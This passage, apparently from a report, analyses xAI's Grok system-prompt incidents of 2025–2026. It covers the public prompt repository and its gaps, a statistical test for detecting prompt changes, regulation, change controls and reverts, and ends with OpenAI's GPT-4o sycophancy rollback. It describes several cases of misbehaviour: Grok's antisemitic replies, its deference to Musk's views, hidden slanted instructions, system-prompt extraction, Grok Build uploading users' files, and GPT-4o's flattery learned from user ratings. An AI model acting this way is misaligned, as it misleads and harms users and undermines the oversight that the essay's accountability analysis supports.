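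The repository's history also shows deletions, which users can't discover by asking a chatbot for its current prompt. Wyatt Walls used it to point out that xAI had removed two warnings about trusting X posts and search results. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, by Neumann and colleagues, uses it to reconstruct the edits of 9, 12 and 15 July.

On 15 July, xAI referred people to the repository when it announced fixes for Grok 4's answers about its surname and its searches for Musk's views. Willison linked to both commits that day. The New York Times ran old prompts from the files to compare them, and Kröger and Barkett used the Grok 4 prompt to test a method for detecting changes.

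But the published text also misled people. Willison first guessed that two lines in it had caused the antisemitic posts, and he soon had to correct himself. The guess was sensible, since the lines were new and suspicious, and they were the only changes he could see. A partial record can be worse than none in this respect, because readers tend to look for the cause among the lines they have.

### The instructions missing from the history

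The repository's main failure involved the old instructions that xAI blamed in its apology. Willison searched the published history for one of them and found that it had never been there.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. xAI called the instructions deprecated, and if it stopped using them before mid-May, it had no reason to post them. If it was still using them after that, the repository was incomplete from early on. Either way, the published prompt did not include them during the 16 hours when the bot was receiving them.

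Willison proposed that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. The deployment software would also copy the prompt to GitHub, so nobody could forget to post a change or post it late. Outsiders could also treat the date of each commit as the date the change took effect.

In July, this would have revealed the extra instructions only if the software had published the assembled prompt, with users' posts and personal details removed. Those instructions were not in the template, so software that copied only the template would have published the same file as before.

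xAI could, for example, have sent a harmless test request through the live system every ten minutes and published the full text that reached the model. Eleven new instructions would then have appeared on GitHub shortly after 11 p.m. on 7 July. Someone would still have had to notice them on a Monday night, and the public would have had to trust xAI to publish the real text. xAI does not seem to have adopted any version of the proposal.

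### Grok 4 Heavy and Grok Build

On the day he made that proposal, Willison also wrote about a report that xAI had begun to hide a prompt. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had relayed an account from an anonymous user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses more computation for each answer and cost $300 a month at the time. When asked for its system prompt, Heavy replied that it could not show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy answered "Yes."

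The answer is weak evidence because the question already contained the explanation. Willison soon added two corrections. In the first, he suggested that the website might have failed to display text containing tags in angle brackets, which xAI apparently uses in the prompt. When another user asked Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores, a prompt began to appear.

In the second correction he pointed out that this prompt might not have been Heavy's own. Heavy can search the web and could have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt there. Once a prompt is published, a user who gets that text from a chatbot with search can't be sure that it is the chatbot's own instructions. Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell, and the report doesn't establish that xAI was hiding anything.

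In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, could upload the whole folder in which they ran it. One user said it had uploaded passwords and private documents. Within about a day the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had disabled the uploads and released the tool's code, including some of its prompts, as Willison (2026) describes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*.

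The release had 844,530 lines of code, including the prompts for the main agent and the helper agents it delegates to. The helpers' prompt contained a rule against revealing it. SpaceXAI released everything as a single commit, so readers can see Grok Build's instructions as of mid-July 2026 but not any earlier versions. As in May 2025, the company published its prompts after a scandal and didn't include the ones from before it.

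### Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps the old versions available, so readers can see changes there too. For example, Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the original October 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version that replaced it in January 2026. In April he had used an AI agent to turn Anthropic's page into a GitHub history, with the publication dates as commit dates.

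The archive shows changes in policy as well as style. Neumann and colleagues found that within months Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic content of that kind. A user whose story Claude had suddenly refused to continue could have found the reason in the archive.

Anthropic's record has gaps as well. It doesn't cover the API, Claude Cowork or Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The Future of Life Institute cites Willison's May 2025 finding that Anthropic had also left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The model reads those descriptions, and they affect when it searches and what it does with the results.

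For coding tools the order is almost reversed, because OpenAI makes Codex's instructions public but not ChatGPT's:

| Company | Chat products | API | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Published from May 2025; last known update around November 2025 | Added text published by November 2025 | Grok Build prompts published in July 2026, without history |
| Anthropic | Current and past versions published | Not published | Not published |
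| OpenAI | Not published | Not published | Codex instructions published |

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of the leading systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Some of these companies release their models' weights, which lets anyone run the model with their own prompt but doesn't reveal the prompt used in the company's own chatbot.

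The institute was more generous to xAI, writing that the company regularly released the full text of the prompt used across its products. The July episode contradicts this, since the bot had received eleven instructions that were not in the repository. The entry fairly describes xAI's policy, which was much more open than most competitors', but it doesn't show that the published prompts were complete.

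Its account of why xAI opened the repository also misdates the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. Both the summer and November 2025 editions give the date as February 2024, but the URL of the Fortune article that the institute cites confirms that it was February 2025. The error makes the gap between the February and May incidents appear to be fifteen months, when it was less than three.

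Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with a failing grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. These grades cover safety as a whole, so prompts account for little of the difference.

The repository was always unusual for xAI, which otherwise disclosed little about its models. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, xAI earned no points for information about its models, a category that includes facts as basic as what kinds of input a model accepts. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI also earned none. Publishing a prompt is a smaller disclosure and reveals little about how a company trained its model.

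### Testing for a change from outside

When a company doesn't publish its prompts, outsiders can still look for changes in the answers. Kröger and Barkett compared two batches of answers, shuffling them to allow for chance. Their test is based on Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues devised in 2025 to find out whether someone had copied a secret prompt.

The lists of numbers that represent the answers are called embeddings, or vectors. The tester averages the vectors in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages *a* and *b*, which is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The tester then runs a permutation test, shuffling the answers to each question separately and recalculating the similarity each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity no higher than the original. If it is below 0.05, the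 tester concludes that something has changed.

Suppose a tester asks five questions 20 times each in March and again in April, and the average answer vectors for the two months have a similarity of 0.95. The tester shuffles each question's answers between the two months 1,000 times. If only four shuffles give a similarity of 0.95 or less, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If 400 do, the p-value is 0.4, and the answers differ no more than answers to the same prompt normally would. Shuffling within each question matters because answers about religion and taxes have very different vectors. If the tester mixed them, one group could end up with more answers about religion, which would hide the effect of the prompt.

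Kröger and Barkett first tried short prompts they had written for the study. In one experiment, they added a religious outlook to a neutral prompt. Across three models, the test caught 222 of 231 changes and raised 3 false alarms in 69 unchanged pairs. In a harder experiment, they told the models to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and then asked only general political questions, so a person reading a few of the answers might well have noticed nothing. The test caught 185 of 186 changes, with 2 false alarms in 114 unchanged pairs.

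The perfect score in the Grok 4 trial is weaker evidence that the test can detect small edits, because all 37 changed pairs involved the same rewritten prompt. The 13 unchanged pairs are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. A test with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising none on 13 unchanged pairs.

Monitoring a live chatbot would be harder, because a new model also triggers the test and xAI releases one every few months. Grok also searches the web, so a big news story could change its answers overnight. A daily test with a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 18 false alarms a year by chance, although a stricter threshold would reduce that. The faulty update of 7 July lasted only 16 hours, so a daily test could have missed it.

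A positive result also doesn't identify the cause. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* lists several other places where a company can change an answer, such as a classifier that blocks a request or a filter that alters the reply, and notes that outsiders usually can't tell them apart. A negative result means only that the evidence was insufficient.

The same method could, however, check a company's published prompt. A tester would run that prompt through the API and compare the answers with the website's. Similar answers would be consistent with the company's claim to be using the published text, but wouldn't prove it. If the API and the website used the same model and search tools but gave clearly different answers, the tester would have reason to ask what else the website adds.

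Kröger and Barkett knew that xAI had used a clearly biased prompt on 14 May 2025, but the company never released it, so they had only a simulated edit to work with.

### What the rules require

A company that publishes its prompts does so almost entirely by choice. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, found only eight government documents that deal explicitly with system prompts. In December 2025, for instance, the UK told public bodies to document the prompts of their AI projects. An Australian agency applies change control to prompts in a trial of AI that evaluates bids for government contracts. Neither rule would apply to a public chatbot on X.

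The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, two days after xAI switched off the bot. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Under Measure 7.1, companies that sign must describe how they intend a model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They must also provide the system prompt.

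xAI announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter, though not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It has therefore committed itself to Measure 7.1, but the code is not law, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The description goes into a report for the European Commission's AI Office, and the people who evaluate the model should receive it too. The measure doesn't require the company to show the prompt to the public.

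*Prompt Governance?* also criticizes the code for not requiring companies to keep past versions of a prompt, log changes, or re-evaluate the model after an edit. A single copy of Grok's prompt would have gone out of date quickly. If xAI had handed over the bot's prompt on 8 July 2025, the published version would have changed by the next day, again on 12 July and again on 15 July. The phrase "the system prompt" is also a problem because it implies there is only one, while Grok had several, and software could add to each of them.

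The lack of a rule about new evaluations also affects safety tests. xAI evaluated Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, according to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). This is good practice, because users get the model with that prompt. But the results apply to the prompt used at the time, which xAI could change the next day. Without a current record of the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the results still describe the product.

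The relevant US rules concern government purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company may disclose its system prompt or other documents as evidence of neutrality. Guidance issued that December by the White House budget office sets minimum disclosures that don't include the prompt, though agencies can ask for it if they think they need it.

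These rules apply to Grok when the company sells it to federal agencies. They don't cover the @grok bot, and a prompt doesn't become public when an agency obtains it. The order forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model unless a user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". On one reading, a company could meet the second exception by publishing a slanted prompt in a repository, though it is uncertain whether an agency would accept this.

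### How far the text predicts behaviour

The European and American rules both assume that an official who reads a prompt will learn something reliable about the chatbot. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh doubt this. For their review, they narrowed 923 records from a research database to 287 papers published between 2022 and 2025. They sorted the papers' claims into eight groups by purpose, such as alignment, stable behaviour and resistance to attack, and found conflicting claims in every group.

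Papers disagree about stability. Some report that ranking instructions by priority keeps a model consistent. Others find that models sometimes follow a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one, or drift from their instructions over a long conversation. Many developers open a prompt by giving the model a role, such as a helpful assistant or a doctor, but one paper concludes that the effect of such roles may be largely random. Neumann and colleagues warn that officials who rely on a prompt's text could get a "false sense of control", and that a company could satisfy them with a well-written prompt that its model doesn't follow.

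The review is better evidence of disagreement among papers than of failure. It collects claims without weighing the quality of the experiments behind them, and the papers cover different models and tasks. An instruction that had no effect on an older model in 2023 might work well on a newer one, so opposite findings can both be correct for the models tested.

Grok's history supports the doubts about prediction, though. In the Times's tests, about a third of its answers moved to the left. Readers of the repository in July 2025 could reasonably have expected a move to the right on every subject, because they knew xAI had told Grok to distrust the media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

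Prompt text is better evidence of what a company wanted than of how its model behaves. The February instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump didn't fully work, but its wording was still damaging because it showed, more clearly than any test of the answers could have, what someone at xAI had asked Grok to do.

Neumann and colleagues want regulators to keep asking for prompts, but also to request a history of the changes, the reasons for them, and tests of how the whole system behaves. They say companies should set clear pass marks for those tests and meet them before a new prompt goes live. xAI's repository provided the history for some of its products for about six months, but it never included test results.

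## Who could change the prompt, and which controls would have caught each change

xAI's review of prompt changes failed in three different ways in 2025. In February, by Igor Babuschkin's account, the instruction about Musk and Trump went through review and the reviewers missed it. In May someone "circumvented" review, as xAI put it in the statement that VentureBeat reprinted. In July engineers updated some code, and old instructions that xAI had stopped using came back with it.

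A control that would have stopped one of these changes might not have stopped the others. The table gives the likely result for six common controls, assuming xAI had set each one up properly. xAI has never described its own controls in detail. After the May incident, heise online pointed out in *Manipulation of the system prompt* that the company hadn't explained why nobody noticed the edit at first.

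| Control | February: reviewers missed an edit | May: an edit avoided review | July: an update added old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few people can change the live prompt | No help | Might have prevented it | No help |
| A second person must approve each change | Failed in practice | Yes, if software enforces it | Unlikely |
| Servers load only reviewed files | No help | Yes | No help |
| Software compares a fingerprint of the assembled prompt with the approved one | No help | Yes, if it covers every step | Yes |
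| Engineers test Grok's behaviour after every change | Yes, with a question about Musk | Yes, if nobody can skip the tests | Probably, with hostile threads |
| Engineers delete unused code | No help | No help | Yes |

Most of these controls have counterparts in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from NIST, the US agency for technical standards. NIST wrote it mainly for federal computer systems, and it doesn't bind xAI, but it shows what a careful operator would do.

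### Access, approval and reviewed files

The simplest control is to let very few people change the live prompt. NIST's rule on this is CM-5. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* allows only qualified and authorized people to start a change, and has the organization keep access records so that it can investigate unauthorized changes. Open Security Architecture lists an optional addition that limits who can alter a live system and requires regular reviews of their access. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) applies CM-5 even to its low-impact systems, so this is a fairly basic precaution.

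Letting fewer people change the prompt would have made the May edit less likely, but whoever made it might have kept access under any reasonable restriction. Someone has to be able to fix the bot at any hour. Companies often handle this with an emergency account that skips approval but alerts colleagues as soon as anyone uses it. An alert at 3:15 a.m., when the edit was made, would have given xAI a chance to read it hours before users noticed its effects.

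Another option under CM-5 is dual authorization, in which a change takes effect only after two people approve it. If only company policy requires the second approval, anyone with access can ignore it, which is roughly what xAI said happened in May. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces NIST's main change-control rule, including a stricter version for high-impact systems, where software blocks a change until the designated people approve it.

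Such a block would not have helped in February, when reviewers apparently approved the line, perhaps because it was buried in a larger update. xAI could require engineers to submit each wording change separately, with Grok's answers from before and after the edit. A reviewer who saw the articles about Musk disappear from an answer about misinformation would have been unlikely to approve the line by accident.

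Servers can also refuse to load a prompt that lacks a digital signature from the review system. The system adds this signature after approval, using a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any server can check. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CM-14* quotes NIST's version of this control, which forbids installing a component without checking it for an approved signature. If someone had typed a sentence straight into the live prompt in May, the signature would no longer have matched, and the servers could have kept the old version. The July text would have passed the check because it was already in code that xAI meant to run.

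### Fingerprints and behaviour tests

Signatures apply to files, whereas a fingerprint check applies to the assembled prompt.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and adding a comma gives a completely different one. xAI could store the hash of the approved prompt and have software compute a new one just before the prompt reaches the model. If the two differed, the software would hold back the reply and alert someone. NIST describes a similar check, in which a network identifies a device by a hash of its configuration, and warns that engineers have to manage updates carefully or the device will no longer match.

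The software has to hash only the text the company wrote, because the rest of the prompt (the user's question, the thread and the search results) is different every time. It also needs a hash for every legitimate version of that text. A template with three on/off switches has eight versions, which is manageable. One with twenty switches has more than a million, so engineers would do better to hash each block of instructions separately and reject any block whose hash isn't on the approved list.

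The hash check would have flagged the first reply after the 7 July update, because the prompt text contained eleven extra instructions. It would also have caught the May edit, unless the person who made the edit could also replace the stored hash. If Colin Fraser was right that the May instruction was in the earlier search step, xAI would have needed a second check there. The check would not have flagged the February edit, because an edit that passes review gets a new approved hash.

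Engineers have to test the model's behaviour to find out what an approved sentence does. They keep a fixed set of questions and threads, run them through the old and new versions, and compare the answers. Under CM-3, it is standard to test changes to moderate- and high-impact systems before they are final.

The line added in February would have shown up only in a test that asked who spreads misinformation and supplied search results about Musk. Almost any set of questions would have exposed the May change, since even a photo of a show dog triggered the fault. Catching the July change would have required many test threads in which users try to draw out hateful replies. If a fault appears in 2 percent of such threads, a run of 100 has about a 13 percent chance of missing it (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), and a run of 300 has about a 0.2 percent chance.

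The choice of tests mattered for Grok 4 too. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, as saying that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but Hendrycks gave no results. Such tests might reveal that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but they wouldn't reveal that it looks up Musk's opinions before answering. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, cited those searches as an undocumented behaviour that appeared after release.

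### Why a rule about prompt edits would have missed July

In May xAI promised that employees would not be able to modify the prompt without review. Keeping that promise might not have prevented the July failure because, according to xAI, nobody edited the prompt on the night of 7 July.

A reviewer normally reads a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds or removes. As an invented example, suppose an old function in xAI's code appended the eleven instructions, and an engineer changed a setting elsewhere that made the function run again. The diff would show the changed setting but not the line about offending people who are politically correct, because that line was already in the code. The reviewer could read the whole diff carefully and approve it without knowing that Grok's instructions had changed.

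The first step in CM-3 is to decide which kinds of change need control. For a chatbot, the useful definition is any change that can alter the text the model receives, whichever file it is in. Sending all of that code to a prompt reviewer would be slow, but software can do most of the sorting by assembling the prompt for a few dozen sample requests with the old and new code, and calling in a person only if the text written by the company differs. If one of the samples had triggered the same action as in the live system, this check would have shown someone at xAI the eleven instructions before the update went out.

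Deleting the instructions when xAI stopped using them would have taken even less work. Version control keeps deleted code, so engineers can restore it if they need it.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

In 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after an update activated code it had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

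The old code was a function called Power Peg, part of the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A counter stopped it once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg, so nothing would stop it if it ran again.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on/off flag to activate the new code. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. On 1 August, orders with the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades.

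Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the program kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

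The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented Knight's accident. It also criticised the firm's response to an earlier one. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. xAI's May 2025 promise was similarly narrow. It covered employees editing the prompt without review, but not other ways the wrong text could reach the model.

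Knight's failure differs from xAI's on some technical points. Comparing the code on Knight's eight servers would have exposed the fault, whereas xAI's servers may all have been running the code its engineers meant to deploy. Knight's error was also easy to define, because a broker should not buy more shares than its customer ordered. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Software can't identify an antisemitic reply by simple arithmetic, though a filter can detect one with fair accuracy.

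Knight and xAI were also in very different legal positions. Knight was subject to a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of automated trading, and it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant, who would send the same report to Knight and the SEC. No regulator seems to have published a comparable investigation of xAI's July update, so the public knows about it mostly from xAI. Knight also lost its own money, while most of the harm from Grok's posts fell on people outside xAI.

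### When the chief executive wants the change

NIST lets each organization choose the person or board that approves changes, so Musk could have named himself the approver at xAI. In the summer of 2025 he said publicly how he wanted Grok's answers to change, and in one case he promised to fix an answer by the next morning.

An engineer who edits the prompt in response to a public complaint from Musk and skips review has still made an unauthorized edit, because a complaint is not approval of any particular wording. If it counted as approval, the review rules would not constrain edits on the subjects Musk cares about most. xAI could avoid this by separately recording who chose the aim of an edit and who approved its wording.

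There is a good case for letting the owner choose the aim. A newspaper's owner can set its editorial line, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. A chatbot also has to handle topics like abortion or immigration somehow, and even an answer meant to be neutral depends on someone's judgement of what neutral means. If Musk doesn't make that judgement, employees or a committee will, and the public knows far less about their politics than about his. An outside board could also veto opinions it disliked and claim to be doing so for safety.

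The newspaper comparison works less well for hidden instructions in a product that people use to check facts. The February instruction hid evidence about Musk on a question in which he had an obvious interest. A newspaper that did this would be suppressing news, and its right to an editorial line would be a poor defence.

Independent review could also help Musk. A reviewer who spent a day running The New York Times's questions could have warned him before the release that some of Grok's answers were moving left. Reviewers would check whether an edit has the effect its author wants, and whether it also makes Grok do something the company has ruled out, such as praise Hitler. They would not need a veto over Grok's politics, but they would have to be able to refuse an edit even when Musk wanted it quickly.

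That is a lot to ask of an employee. NIST puts security and privacy specialists on the board that approves changes to its more important systems, but they usually work for the same boss as everyone else. In June 2026 Devin Kim, an engineer who had left xAI the previous September, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, alleging that he had been fired for raising safety concerns. According to iFeng's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Kim says he repeatedly criticised xAI for not putting safety first in Grok's development and was particularly worried that Grok might incite discrimination. Neither company had commented when the article appeared.

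The rule that Knight broke makes the chief executive partly responsible for the firm's controls by requiring him to certify every year that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and hadn't noticed the difference. A signature is therefore weak evidence that controls work. But if Musk had signed a certification for Grok, he would have found it harder to treat a bypassed review or leftover code as somebody else's responsibility.

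### The senators' questions

In a letter to Musk dated 21 July 2025 and published by the U.S. Senate, members of Congress asked which additional checks xAI had put in place after promising them in May. They also asked what tests xAI completes before it updates Grok, whether it had followed a different process in May or July, and whether any test had shown signs of antisemitism beforehand. They requested written answers by 11 August.

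The members of Congress asked a good question about the promised checks, but the wording of their other questions made it easy for xAI to avoid discussing the July failure. They asked about an update released on 4 July, the day Musk announced his improvements. Ten days before the letter, however, xAI had blamed the code change of 7 July. xAI could have answered fully and truthfully about the 4 July update without mentioning that change. The members also didn't ask who controls the code that assembles the prompt.

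Any answer xAI gave about its checks has not made its way into the safety policies it has published since.

### xAI's safety framework

The main policy of this kind is the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The version dated 30 December 2025 lists system prompts, safety training and filters among xAI's safeguards against people who want help with weapons or other serious crimes (xAI, 2025). The prompt gives the model "high-priority instructions" to refuse such requests. xAI also uses it to tell models not to deceive users.

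An edit to the prompt can weaken a safeguard, but xAI set out no procedure for making edits. Its framework doesn't cover who may edit the prompt, who must approve changes, or whether anyone must test the model again afterwards.

A prompt change can push a model past the limits xAI set for itself. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Suppose a model answers 6 of 200 such questions (3 percent) and passes. A week later, someone adds a line to the prompt telling it to be less squeamish about controversial subjects, and it now answers 14 (7 percent). The model no longer meets the limit, but nobody will know until someone repeats the test.

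xAI wrote the framework mostly for catastrophic risks, partly to comply with a California law, and antisemitic posts are outside that purpose. A company may also have internal procedures that it doesn't publish. But in the same document xAI presents Grok's public presence on X as a safety advantage, because staff can watch its replies and respond rapidly. On 8 July they noticed the antisemitic replies only on the morning after the update.

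xAI (2026) has since issued a new version, effective 30 June 2026, which appears to be the latest. System prompts are still among the safeguards, and there is still no procedure for changing them. The 1-in-20 limit is gone. xAI now lists events that may lead it to evaluate a model again, including the release of an updated model and a serious incident. A prompt edit isn't on the list. It could fall under the last item, a reason to believe that the basis for accepting a risk has materially changed, but someone would already have to suspect that the edit mattered.

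The security section is more relevant to the May edit. xAI counts insiders among the threats it plans for, and it promises to give people only the access they need and to review that access regularly. These rules could have limited who was able to make the edit. But the section is mainly about protecting model weights, personal data and users' content. xAI based it on *NIST SP 800-171r3* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a standard for keeping sensitive government information confidential. The company could meet that standard for its confidential data without applying any of it to the wording of Grok's prompt.

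## What undoing a prompt edit can and cannot repair

Even a company with good controls will sometimes release a bad prompt, and the quickest remedy is usually to restore the old one. Prompts are so short that a company can keep every version at almost no cost, and it can load an old one within minutes without retraining the model. If the reversion turns out to be a mistake, staff can reapply the edit just as fast.

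A revert also requires little understanding of the fault. Engineers don't need to know which of five new sentences is making the bot talk about farm attacks, because restoring the old text removes all five. If they change nothing else, and the same test questions produce the fault before the revert but not after it, the edit very probably caused the fault.

Neumann and colleagues warn that because prompts are convenient to edit, companies may edit them by default, even where another remedy would be more robust, and then find out by trial and error on the public whether the change worked.

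### When a revert works

Reverting a prompt edit fully repairs a fault only if the prompt caused the fault, the company has an earlier version it knows to be good, and staff restore the whole assembled prompt.

An instruction in a system prompt can trigger a tendency that the model already had from training. Removing the instruction then stops the bad replies, but other text with a similar effect, such as a user's request or a post that a search returns, can start them again.

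An earlier prompt is known to work only with the model and tools that engineers tested it with. Some studies in Neumann and colleagues' review found that a prompt's effects vary between models. xAI released Grok 4 a day after the July posts, and a prompt that had caused no problems on Grok 3 would have been untested on Grok 4.

The last version before a fault may also be bad. Just before the update of 7 July, the bot's prompt already contained the weekend's edits, and Grok had posted antisemitic remarks. Going back further would have removed those edits, along with any harmless improvements made since then. It would also have required good records, because frequent changes can make it hard to tell which version was live at a given moment.

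Restoring the template alone may not be enough, because the assembled prompt also includes text that other code adds and any instructions for the search step. Staff also have to put back whatever an edit deleted. For example, deleting the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July did not restore the warnings about X posts and search results that xAI had removed the same weekend it added the line.

### Reverts, patches and the off switch in 2025

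Several of xAI's responses in 2025 were new instructions rather than reversions, and in July the company had to switch the bot off.

| Episode | xAI's response | Was the prompt at fault? | Was there a good earlier version? | Did xAI restore the whole prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: death-penalty answers | Added an instruction | No evidence of it | None known | Not attempted |
| February: line about Musk and Trump | Reverted the edit | Yes | Probably | Apparently |
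| May: "white genocide" replies | Reverted the edit, according to press reports | Yes | Doubtful | Unknown |
| July: antisemitic replies | Deleted a published line, switched the bot off, then removed the old instructions and rebuilt the code | At least partly | Possibly the one from before the 4 July weekend | No, it built a new one |
| July: Grok 4's surname and Musk searches | Added two instructions | Probably not | None, because the model was new | Not attempted |
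| November: praise of Musk | No announced prompt change | Unknown | Unknown | No known attempt |

Removing the February line about Musk and Trump came closest to a complete repair. The edit was a few days old at most and had an obvious purpose, and by early March Grok was again naming Musk without qualification.

The replies about South Africa stopped in May, so the revert fixed the main problem. But the restored prompt may itself have caused the Holocaust reply. xAI evidently considered that version good because it had not yet caused a scandal.

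After the July shutdown, xAI removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", according to its apology as quoted by Maginative, rather than simply restoring the previous version. That may have been wiser than keeping code that contained discarded instructions, but a rebuilt system needs new tests. For the emergency itself, undoing Monday night's update would have been better, because it would have removed the eleven old instructions on Tuesday morning without anyone at xAI having to know they existed.

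Switching the bot off works whatever the cause, including a fault in the weights, and gives engineers time to investigate, but users lose the whole service. xAI's apology, which opened as an update on where the bot had been, came more than three days after the shutdown.

Grok 4 was less than a week old when xAI addressed its faults, so the company had no earlier version to restore and added instructions instead. The same day, however, it restored an older prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. A version history makes it as easy to restore a disputed instruction as to remove one.

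### What remains after a revert

Reverting a prompt affects only new replies, so it does nothing for the woman whom Grok misidentified as Cindy Steinberg. Someone has to find the false posts, delete or correct them, and ideally tell the people who saw them. Deletion removes only the copies on X, and it destroys evidence that outsiders could use to check the company's explanation. X could limit that loss by hiding the posts from the public and keeping them, with their timestamps, for investigators.

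The posts can also affect later answers. In the invented toll example, the instruction to distrust official statistics made Grok answer "Unclear". Suppose the company removes the instruction that evening, and the next morning another user tags Grok in the same thread. The software fetches the thread, so the model receives the earlier "Unclear" as part of the evidence, even though the instruction that produced it is gone. A web search can have the same effect on a larger scale, as when Grok 4 found articles about "MechaHitler" and took the name as its own.

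Engineers can limit this by leaving Grok's posts from the faulty period out of the threads and search results that the model receives. This software change is probably more dependable than instructing the model to disregard such posts. It wouldn't remove screenshots or news articles, which are harder to recognize and some of which are accurate reports that a user may want to read.

Reverting a prompt also leaves tendencies in the weights unchanged. After the July posts, Musk said that hours of work on the prompt could not make up for what the foundation model had absorbed. Posts from an incident can also end up in the training data for later models. A data disclosure at the end of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists public internet data and data from users among the company's training material, and dates the start of Grok 4.1's training to about May 2025. The July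 posts, or articles quoting them, could therefore have been in the training data for the model that praised Musk in November. xAI says it cleans its datasets but doesn't mention this material.

### How OpenAI undid its GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT shortly before Grok's "white genocide" replies. An update to its GPT-4o model made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The dates in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) give an unusually clear comparison between a prompt fix and a model rollback:

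- Thursday 24 April 2025: OpenAI starts releasing the update.
- Friday 25 April: The release is complete, and staff spend the next two days watching usage and feedback.
- Sunday 27 April: By now OpenAI is sure that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: It starts returning all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic to the previous version of the model.
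- About 24 hours later: The rollback is complete.

The prompt fix came first, but OpenAI also changed the weights within a day, which was quick, because it still had the old ones. It spent those 24 hours keeping the service stable rather than training. Editing a prompt is therefore much faster than training a new model, but its speed advantage over restoring an old one is much smaller.

Most of the delay came before either remedy. OpenAI's update had been live for everyone for about two days when the company changed the prompt. Similarly, most of the 16 hours in xAI's July incident had passed before anyone at the company acted.

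OpenAI's explanation changed as it learned more. At first an employee, Aidan McLaughlin, blamed the system message (OpenAI's term for the prompt) for "unintended behavior effects" and announced that the company had "found an antidote". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the text from before and after the fix, which a user had extracted. The earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to "the user’s tone and preference". Ten weeks later xAI blamed a very similar instruction for Grok's antisemitic replies.

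By 2 May, however, OpenAI blamed the training. Developers score a model's answers during training and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score and several other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

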